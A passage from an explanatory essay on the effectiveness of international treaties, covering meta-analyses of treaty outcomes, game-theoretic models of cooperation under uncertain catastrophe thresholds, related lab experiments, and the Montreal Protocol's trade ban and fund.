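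Other studies have found that taxes, smoking bans and warning labels reduce smoking where governments carry them out, so the doubt is about whether a treaty gets governments to do so any faster. A projection from past trends is also a weaker comparison than a group of similar countries without the treaty, because it can't separate the treaty's effect from anything else that changed around 2003. Ten years may also be too short to show an effect, because smoking is often a lifelong habit.

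### A review of 224 studies

The same research group tried to answer this question for treaties in general in a 2022 review. It screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a title that broadly reflects the findings.

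| Policy area | Measurable progress towards the treaties' aims? |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes |
| Environment | No |
| Human rights | No |
| Humanitarian | No |
| Maritime | No |
| Security | No |

Trade is a special case because opening markets tends to benefit each member, and a cheated partner can retaliate with tariffs. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty feature the researchers examined that was associated with better results. Poirier told Nautilus that this meant rules that let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific sanction or consequence. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against the management school because it favours many of these tools.

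Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better. Poirier saw the better results in groups of fewer than about five countries, and suggested that such groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. Poirier and Hoffman add that large conferences working by consensus tend to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Downs and colleagues thought the Mediterranean plan had come about this way.

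According to Hoffman, studies that measured change from a treaty's signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. The researchers infer that treaties work mainly through the pressure and shared expectations that build up during negotiations, rather than through legal obligation. That may be right, but governments also tend to sign treaties when they are already changing course, so we would see the same pattern if von Stein's objection were correct.

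### How much the review can bear

The finished review pooled Z-statistics, which divide a treaty's estimated effect by the uncertainty of the estimate. Uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, so Z rises even if the effect stays the same, and the pooled numbers therefore do not measure the size of effects. The group had originally planned, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), to divide each treaty's effect by the normal variation in the outcome it was meant to change, which gives a measure of size that does not grow just because a study has more data.

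Suppose one treaty cuts a pollutant by 10% and a researcher measures it in 25 countries, while another raises trade by 1% and a researcher measures it in 10,000 records of trade between pairs of countries. If the results vary by 50 percentage points from one record to the next in both cases, then

- the pollution treaty has Z = 10 / (50/√25) = 1
- the trade treaty has Z = 1 / (50/√10,000) = 2.

The trade treaty scores twice as high even though its effect is a tenth as large. Trade economists usually do count each pair of countries in each year separately, so they have far more data than most people who study pollution or torture. Some of the gap between trade and everything else may come from the size of the datasets. Even for trade, the evidence is less uniform than the review suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates of the effect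 of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor from 71 papers, and the estimates differ widely in size and even in direction.

Failing to find an effect is also only weak evidence that there is none. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, examined over 16,000 statistical tests and estimated that the median analysis had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. A study with so little power would find no effect about 90% of the time if a treaty worked and about 95% of the time if it did nothing, so a null result barely helps to distinguish the two. Pooling many studies helps a good deal, but less when they cover matters as different as child labour and shipping.

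Better methods can change a finding of no effect. Isaksen (2018) lists three studies that found no effect from the 1985 sulphur treaty, the one that Helm and Sprinz scored. Isaksen built a new dataset of emissions and estimated how they would have changed if countries had not ratified. Compared with that estimate, the sulphur treaty and two later European agreements on air pollution produced sizeable cuts, according to a London School of Economics summary.

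Claims that treaties cause harm deserve the same caution. Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, citing more child labour and no improvement in health. Yet *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a 2019 study of child deaths and vaccination, was by its own account only the second quantitative analysis of the effects of adopting the convention. The first, by Beth Simmons, found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination. Repressive governments may well sign such treaties for show, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest, but it is harder to believe that signing made them put more children to work.

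Selection bias also affects the finding on enforcement, the one treaty negotiators would most like to use, because penalty clauses aren't assigned to treaties at random. States may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make penalties look more useful than they are. They may also ask for more oversight where they expect cheating, which would make oversight look useless. Poirier and Hoffman advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The argument that deep promises need enforcement gives some support to that advice, but 82 studies of existing treaties aren't enough to justify it on their own.

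The review has a more basic limit for catastrophic risks, because it could not count disasters that never happened. Its 2016 plan admitted only studies with an objective, countable outcome related to health and the social conditions behind it, a definition that included armed conflict and carbon emissions. The ozone agreement is hard to assess for a different reason, since nearly every state joined it and few non-members remain for comparison. The average effect across measurable treaties is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

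An average can be very misleading for transparency, because the term covers both self-reporting and inspection. A government that reports to a human rights committee on its own prisons may face no consequence, whatever the report says. An inspector who finds undeclared plutonium gives other states time to react, which they can do even if the treaty has no penalty clause. Even the penalty in the example of the two polluting countries depends on transparency, and the deeper treaty needs that transparency sooner.

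## Why some threats are easier to cooperate on than others

An average over many treaties also hides how much the problems they address differ. Telegraph standards, for example, were much easier to agree on than quarantine rules. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts decide whether the world gets them. Each type gives governments different reasons to contribute or hold back.

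### Barrett's five types

A single-best-effort good is one that a single country or a small group can supply for everyone, such as the deflection of an asteroid. A country that might be hit has a strong incentive to act, because it would save itself along with everyone else. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, in Resources, considers the case of an asteroid that will strike in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity, and argues that someone would pay to deflect it. Countries may still argue over who should pay, since each would rather that another paid. Whoever has the means can also act without anyone else's consent, which is worrying if the remedy is itself dangerous.

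A weakest-link good depends on the country that does least to provide it. Polio eradication is an example, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. A country has good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, and much less otherwise. Sometimes the weakest country is willing but too poor to do its part, and then the others gain by covering the cost.

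An aggregate-effort good, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so no single country's contribution is essential, and free riding is most tempting for goods of this kind.

Mutual restraint means that states refrain from something each might gain by doing, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint may cost little money, but each state fears falling behind a rival that secretly breaks the agreement, so it wants to know what the others are doing.

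In a coordination problem, each country wants to act as agreed so long as enough others do. In a 2007 Carnegie Council talk on his book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett gives international time as an example. A country that kept its own time would mostly inconvenience itself.

One threat can involve several types. During a pandemic, a vaccine from one laboratory can protect the whole world, but early detection may depend on the country with the worst surveillance. With climate change, cutting emissions is an aggregate effort, while inventing a cheaper battery is closer to a single best effort. So it often helps to classify the part of a threat that an institution deals with, rather than the whole threat.

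### Ten countries with one contribution each

A small model shows how these incentives work. Ten identical countries each decide whether to contribute to some shared protection. Each contribution uses up 1 unit of the contributor's resources and gives all ten countries, including the contributor, a benefit worth 0.3 units, for a total of 3. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 2. But whatever the others do, a country loses 0.7 by contributing, because it gets back only 0.3 of the 1 it gives up. If each country considers only its own gain, none contributes and all end up with 0.

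A treaty can improve on this a little. Suppose its members decide together and do what is best for the group. With k members, each contribution brings the group 0.3k, so contributing is worthwhile when 0.3k is at least 1. Three members would get back only 0.9 for each contribution, but four would get back 1.2, so four is the smallest group that will contribute. Each member then contributes 1 and receives 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2, while the six outsiders each receive 1.2 without contributing.

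This treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining. If one of the four members left, the other three would stop contributing, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.2. If an outsider joined, it would be one of five members getting 0.5 each, instead of the 1.2 it got as an outsider. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the same theory to infectious disease and describes how members reward a country for joining by doing more and punish one for leaving by doing less.

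A treaty of all ten countries would not last. A country that left would get 2.7 instead of 2, because the remaining nine would still be better off contributing. Countries would keep leaving until only four remained. The model doesn't determine which four, and every country would rather be one of the six outside the treaty.

This looks much gloomier than the repeated game between two countries, in which each kept cutting emissions because the other threatened to stop for good. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether countries would carry out such a threat. To punish one deserter, the other nine would each have to give up 1.7 a year, so they would be tempted to forgive it and carry on. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, assumes that they would do so, because members can always renegotiate. If governments can commit to punishments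 that also hurt themselves, treaties should be larger.

The four-member treaty produces a total gain of 8 out of a possible 20 for the ten countries. Changing the benefit of a contribution changes both how many countries join and what share of the possible gain the treaty achieves.

| Benefit of one contribution to each country | Members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten contribute | Share achieved |
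|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9 | 1.8 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

The treaty attracts the most members when cooperation would bring the smallest gains. If contributions are very valuable, two countries will make them on their own, and the others can benefit without contributing. This is another reason, besides those Downs and colleagues gave, why a long list of signatories may mean that a treaty requires little.

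In Barrett's own version of the model, each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before, and the self-enforcing treaty has three members however many countries there are. With 20 countries and the simplest numbers, countries acting alone cut a total of 20 units. The treaty raises the total to 26, but the best total would be 400. The model includes only treaties that rely on promises. Real treaties can do better because they can also offer payments or threaten trade penalties.

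### A catastrophe at a known threshold

Now suppose that the ten contributions would also prevent a catastrophe that costs each country 5, but only if all ten countries contribute. This makes the protection a weakest-link good. If the other nine contribute, the tenth gets 2 by joining them. If it holds back, it gets 2.7 from their contributions but loses 5 in the catastrophe, for a net result of −2.3. No country gains by holding back when the others contribute, so universal contribution is stable without penalties.

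Universal failure is also stable, because a country that contributed alone would not prevent the catastrophe and would end up at −5.7 instead of −5. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others will contribute is above 14%, since 14% of 5 is 0.7, the amount a contribution otherwise loses. This condition is demanding if the others decide independently, because each of them must then be about 80% likely to contribute.

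Treaties suit this problem well because countries can use them to tell one another what they intend, and none has a reason to lie. Barrett describes such an agreement as one that nature enforces.

Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. If governments go by the average, a loss that is equally likely to be 3 or 7 gives them the same incentive as a certain loss of 5. Barrett's example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Everybody knew the date, and governments and companies made the repairs without knowing how much damage to expect. Barrett adds that we will never know whether the repairs averted a crisis or the fears were exaggerated.

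### A threshold that nobody can locate

Cooperation breaks down when nobody knows how many contributions are needed to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each contribution then lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to each country. With the usual 0.3, a contribution returns 0.8 to the country that makes it but costs that country 1, so each country again does better by free riding. If none contributes, the catastrophe is certain and each loses 5, although each would have gained 2 if all had contributed.

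If every other country has contributed, one that holds back makes catastrophe certain when the threshold is known. Here the threshold is uncertain, so holding back adds only a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Each government can therefore correctly conclude that its own contribution probably won't decide the outcome.

A treaty among countries that decide together lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 100% to 80%. Each contribution is now worth 0.8 to every country, so two members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, and no third country gains by joining them.

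Better science could change this, but only if it narrows the range enough. If the threshold could be any of R equally likely numbers, a contribution made within that range returns 0.3 + 5/R. With seven possible numbers, such as four to ten, the return is just over 1, and universal contribution is stable again. With eight, the return is about 0.93, and each government does better by free riding. So researchers could remove much of the uncertainty without changing what any government does, and then make universal contribution stable with one more small improvement.

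Countries are also more likely to cooperate when the catastrophe would be worse. If each country stood to lose more than 7, every country would contribute whatever the others did, even if the threshold could be anywhere from one to ten. But in practice, even a threat to human survival may not be enough to make countries act. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change could be unlimited. Barrett points out that, if so, each country should put its economy on a war footing at once, without waiting for anyone else, yet none has. The necessary loss also grows with the number of countries. With 200 countries and a threshold anywhere from one to 200, each contribution would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, so each country would have to stand to lose more than 140. Governments would also have to count all of that loss, including whatever falls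 on later generations.

In Barrett's more detailed model, even slight uncertainty makes cooperation much harder. Twenty countries must cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. If they know the figure exactly, they can coordinate on it as long as the catastrophe would cost each of them at least 421. If they know only that the figure lies between 590 and 610, coordination can rule out the catastrophe only if it would cost each of them at least 8,703. The uncertainty makes little difference to whether prevention is worthwhile for the world as a whole, which requires that the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50 in the first case and 55 in the second.

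Dangers other than climate change also have hidden thresholds. Enough debris in orbit could set off a chain of collisions that makes some orbits unusable, and enough use of an antibiotic allows resistant strains to take over. Fish stocks can collapse if they fall below a minimum population, but nobody knows that minimum or can count the fish directly.

Negotiators can sometimes change countries' incentives without waiting for better measurements. The ozone treaty did this by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. Governments also reduced oil pollution from tankers by agreeing on standards for building the ships, rather than limits on how much oil crews could discharge. Such a standard becomes more attractive to each country as others adopt it, so the problem becomes one of coordination.

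### Testing the theory on students

Economists and biologists have tested these predictions by paying people to play similar games. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

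When the risk was 90%, only five of ten groups reached €120, although a student who paid a fair share kept €20 and one who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 if the group failed. Most groups failed at the lower risks, but this is less alarming. At a 10% risk, a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed, so it made sense to let the group fail.

Milinski told Inter Press Service that it was "the most frustrating experiment" of his career. After seeing one player being greedy, other students stopped paying too. Contributions rose sharply again near the end, but half the groups missed the target, some by a few euros.

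Barrett thinks these groups failed mainly because the students couldn't communicate, and has worked out what a treaty would do in the same game. If all six joined, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one refused to join, the other five could commit €84 between them, or €16.80 each, and leave the outsider to find the remaining €36. The outsider would keep €4 by paying and could expect no more than that by refusing to pay, so Barrett assumes that the outsider pays. The members then keep €23.20 each, while the outsider keeps €16 less than by joining. This depends on the members committing first. If the outsider could convincingly refuse to pay anything, the other five would do better to pay €24 each than to let the fund fail.

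Some evidence suggests that communication helps groups cooperate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three of the six players pay the maximum for three rounds and the other three pay nothing, leaving them richer. When the players took over, the richer ones kept paying less than the poorer ones. Groups that could announce pledges succeeded much more often, because rich players could promise to make up the difference and poor players believed them.

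In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and tested the effect of uncertainty. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and €20 in reserve, and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15.

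The students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, both non-binding, before buying chips in a single game. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each student ended with €12.50 more than the reserve if everyone bought 15, and €4 less than the reserve if nobody bought any.

Eight of the ten groups reached the known threshold. In each of the two that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, no group bought enough to be safe, and nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss. No group was safe when both were uncertain.

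Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation fails. They tested three narrower ranges with another 300 students and reused the two matching sets of results from 2012. Their formula for the widest range that still allows cooperation is the loss divided by the difference between the cost of a chip and its return to the buyer. Here that gives 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. They therefore expected groups to succeed when the range was 145 to 155 (10 chips wide) and to fail when it was 140 to 160.

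| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips per group | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Groups in the second row did better than it appears, because the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, no group bought more than 139 chips, just short of the range.

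The experiments used only ten groups for each version, but the contrast is too large to be luck. Across both papers, 22 of the 30 groups on the favourable side of the line made themselves safe, and none of the 40 on the other side did. The theory was less accurate about how much people give. Purely selfish students would have bought no chips beyond the line, but the actual groups bought 77 to 117 each, and the amount fell gradually as the range widened. Many students bought only the ten cheap chips.

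When the threshold was known, nearly all the students proposed the right target and kept their pledges. When the range was widest, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Many students said they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute.

### Early warnings

If uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation, a warning that reduces the uncertainty might help. Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, and climate scientists hope to use such signs as warnings. But the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew the threshold's range from the start, whereas a real warning would come after years of inaction.

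Hurlstone and colleagues therefore returned to Milinski's game with six players and ten rounds. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, gave each 40 Australian dollars, and told them they would lose 90% of what they had left if their group fell short of the threshold. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty initially knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, without advance notice, ten of these groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132.

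| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% | 42% |
| Warning: $84–156 | 40% | 38% |
| Warning: $108–132 | 70% | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no detectable effect, but the precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game by a statistically significant amount. It also seems to have helped some groups succeed, but the difference between three successes in ten and seven in ten was not statistically significant, so a larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

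Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. An extra $2 from each player, on top of a fair share of $20, would have been enough. Hurlstone and colleagues see this as a failure to take precautions, but their own calculations suggest a simpler explanation. They estimated that self-interested players would stop at about $125, and the groups averaged $124. The warning gave players a reason to contribute enough to get inside the range, but free riding kept them from reaching the top of it.

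Hurlstone and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty does less harm when people play repeatedly, since groups with no warning still had a 42% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with almost no chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range. I suspect most of this gap comes from the different ranges in the two studies rather than from repeated play.

If the range of possible thresholds starts at $0, every dollar raises a group's chance of success, so a group that gave $101 out of a possible $240 had a 42% chance, whereas a group that buys 77 chips has no chance if the range starts at 100.

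These results also don't give climate science a target for precision, because the uncertainty that people can tolerate depends on what a contribution costs and how much they stand to lose, which vary from one problem to another. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may have to locate a tipping point to within 10% to 30% of its value. But their successful warning placed the threshold within 10% of the midpoint, and Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed when they knew it to within 7%.

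### How far students can stand in for governments

Barrett told Columbia Magazine that game theory is "a structured way of imagining" how countries might behave with and without a treaty. The experiments add real people and real money, but they involve few players and small sums. Players in the Australian study were students, who took home about $20 on average. All but one of the 20 earlier studies that Barrett and Dannenberg listed in 2012 also used students.

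The small sums are probably not the biggest problem. The theory depends on the ratio of costs to benefits, and a government facing the same ratio in billions would face the same temptation. Students may be more generous with €10 than a finance ministry would be with a national budget, but that would mean the experiments overstate how easy it is to cooperate.

Several other features of these games probably made cooperation easier than it is among governments. The groups had six or ten members, while a global treaty has nearly 200, and Milinski expects cooperation to fall as groups grow. Players in most of the games were also in identical positions, so they could easily see what a fair share was. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game with starting sums from €20 to €60 and found that players shared the burden unfairly.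 Governments also disagree about who caused a problem and who can afford to fix it, questions the students did not have to settle.

The students also knew the exact odds. A computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range with definite limits, and a group that reached the upper limit was safe. Governments have no such assurance. One widely cited estimate is that the polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but the true figure could lie outside that range. Barrett notes that a range with a definite upper limit is unusually favourable to coordination because it gives countries an obvious place to stop.

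But governments have advantages the students lacked. Diplomats can talk for years, and *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that even simple messages about mood and prospects helped groups, including culturally mixed ones. The messages had no effect on committed free riders. States also know one another and will meet again, whereas the students were anonymous and many played for money only once.

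Governments also act through ministers, who answer to voters, industries and parliaments that may want different things, and who may leave office before a pledge they signed falls due. This could make states less reliable than students, or more reliable if a law or a public campaign holds later governments to the pledge.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about incentives than about success rates. The collapse when the threshold becomes uncertain follows from a simple calculation and appeared in both one-round and ten-round games, so we can reasonably expect governments to face the same incentive. The figure of eight groups in ten is almost no guide to how often real negotiations will succeed. Players in the Australian study could see after every round who was keeping a pledge, but they could not fine a player who broke one or refuse to trade with one who stayed out, whereas states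 can write a treaty that allows both.

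## Agreements that enforce themselves: the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, requires its members to stop trading the chemicals it controls with countries outside the treaty. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, rise to that height and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring.

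Every member of the United Nations joined the ozone treaty, although theory suggests that most countries will free ride on an aggregate-effort good like protecting the ozone layer. By November 2026 they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty.

### How the treaty works

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in Montreal. At first they agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and to freeze their use of halons, a group of chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

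Each limit is a percentage of what a country used in the past. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, list the limits for the pesticide methyl bromide. From 1995, rich countries could use no more than they had in 1991. The limit fell to 75% of that amount in 1999, 50% in 2001, 30% in 2003 and zero in 2005, apart from some exempt uses in farming. The treaty counts a country's use as its production plus imports minus exports. Officials can check chemical plants and customs records much more easily than leaks from millions of refrigerators.

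Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person got later deadlines. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Of the treaty's 198 parties, 147 are in the developing group.

Extra time was not enough to get China and India to join at first. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing ones the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of re-equipping a refrigerator factory. Its executive committee has seven members from each group, so neither can control the money alone. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. China joined in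 1991 and India in 1992.

Three expert panels, covering the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs, report to the members at least every four years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries helped write and review the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, produced with UN bodies. Many of the technology panel's experts come from industry, so governments hear from engineers who know where companies can already stop using a chemical.

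Members can act on these reports without negotiating a new treaty. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered through an adjustment, which binds every member after about six months. An adjustment can pass by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the rich and the developing countries, although in practice members have always agreed by consensus. A country that dislikes an adjustment has to comply or leave the treaty. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Through adjustments and amendments, members tightened the CFC target for rich countries from a 50% cut by 1999 to a complete end by 2000, and then moved that date up to 1996.

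Members that miss a deadline mostly get help. Lundberg and colleagues note that the other members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, but only in extreme cases. Those rights include trade and money from the fund, so losing them is a real threat. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for CFCs, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its plants. Russia closed them by the end of 2000. Both the management school and the enforcement school could cite this case as support.

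### Why the trade ban made joining attractive

Treaty members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs from them. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they met the treaty's limits without joining.

The earlier model of ten identical countries illustrates what such a ban does. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives every country 0.3. Suppose each country also gains 0.2 per trading partner from trade in the controlled goods, and the ban stops this trade between members and outsiders.

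| How many of the other nine have joined | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

When few others have joined, a country that joins pays for its contribution and loses most of its trade. Once seven others have joined, it does better by joining than by staying out. The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which it is stable either for no country to join or for every country to join.

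No country wants to join first in such a game. The negotiators therefore agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. A country could sign early without risk because it would have no obligations until enough others had signed. In the model, a rule that the treaty starts only once it has eight members would have the same effect.

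The threat to ban trade is also easier to believe than a threat to stop protecting the ozone layer. In the earlier model, nine countries lost 1.7 each when they gave up their own contributions to punish a deserter. If they refuse to trade with it instead, they lose 0.2 each. Barrett points out that members may gain from the ban. Without it, CFC factories could move to countries outside the treaty and sell to customers inside, so companies that had given up CFCs had reason to want the ban enforced. Proposals for climate clubs rely on a similar penalty for outsiders.

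South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, stayed out at first but joined in 1992, and writers on the treaty often credit the trade ban. In a statistical study, Lundberg and colleagues found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the treaty's amendments sooner, especially when those agreements mentioned ozone-depleting substances. This suggests that governments ratified partly to protect their trade. But the Multilateral Fund and the trade ban began at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how many countries either would have brought in alone.

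### Ozone since 1987

CFCs stay in the air for a long time, more than a century in the case of CFC-12, so the ozone layer was always going to recover slowly, even after factories stopped making them. NOAA reports that chlorine in the lower atmosphere from the controlled chemicals fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020. Chlorine from short-lived chemicals outside the treaty rose by about 2 parts per trillion a year, which offset a small part of that decline. Ozone-depleting substances high above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, measured against their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

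The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reports that 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. A year later the hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to unusually strong winds around the pole, which trapped cold air there, and notes that ozone inside the hole was less depleted than in the early 2000s.

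Recovery is also less certain away from the Antarctic. The 2022 assessment found that ozone was recovering in the upper stratosphere, but it had only limited evidence and low confidence that the total amount of ozone overhead had begun to recover. Models predict a small recovery in the lower stratosphere at middle latitudes, but measurements have not shown it.

A loophole in the treaty is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstocks would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstock leaks and space debris could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, into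 the 2070s.

These delays are small compared with what might have happened. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, with production growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost 67% of its ozone, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. NOAA's assessment estimates that the cuts will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which emissions grew by 3–3.5% a year.

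These models show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they are a poor estimate of what the treaty achieved because they count every cut anyone made as an effect of the treaty. At 3% a year, production grows tenfold in 78 years, and governments are very unlikely to have done nothing while the ozone disappeared.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Sceptics can make a strong case that the treaty addressed an easy problem. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies that owned the substitutes could expect to profit from a ban on CFCs, which were cheap and had long been out of patent.

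The United States also had reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if only the United States made the treaty's cuts, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If every country took part, they would gain about $3.6 trillion. By those estimates, the largest user of CFCs was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden did the same at around that time.

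The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined the cuts countries made in the late 1980s and concluded in 1997 that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. Many countries had cut by more than the treaty required before its limits took effect, and richer countries had generally cut more, as one would expect if each was simply choosing how much protection it wanted. If that is right, the first treaty was like the 1985 sulphur treaty, in which most of the cuts would probably have happened anyway.

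Barrett accepts that the economics were favourable, but argues that they do more to explain why the United States acted than why every country did. I think this is the stronger argument. Suppose the countries willing to act alone had used 85% of the world's CFCs and had given them up completely, while use in the rest grew by 7% a year. Total use would have returned to its old level in about 28 years, and perhaps sooner if factories had moved to the countries without limits. The trade ban and the fund were aimed at those countries.

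The timing also supports the reply. World production of CFCs fell after the spray-can scare of the 1970s but was rising again by the mid-1980s as other uses grew. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed the search when they seemed likely. So substitutes were close to ready partly because companies expected regulation. American rules alone might have had some of that effect, but American industry endorsed international limits in 1986 because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if only the United States acted.

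Murdoch and Sandler's evidence covers only the first, shallow stage of the treaty, so it can't show that countries would have gone on to eliminate almost 100 chemicals. The later record is ambiguous too. Lundberg and colleagues found that developing countries on average began cutting before their own limits applied, which could mean that the limits weren't needed or that the fund was already paying for the cuts.

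Few studies have tried to settle the matter with modern statistical methods, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. Their own study, on a narrower question, found that countries used more ozone-depleting substances after signing a new regional trade agreement, though usually still within the treaty's limits. Countries largely avoided this increase when the agreement had a clause about the treaty or the chemicals, whether or not the clause was enforceable. This suggests that referring to a treaty that already has penalties may be enough to prevent the increase.

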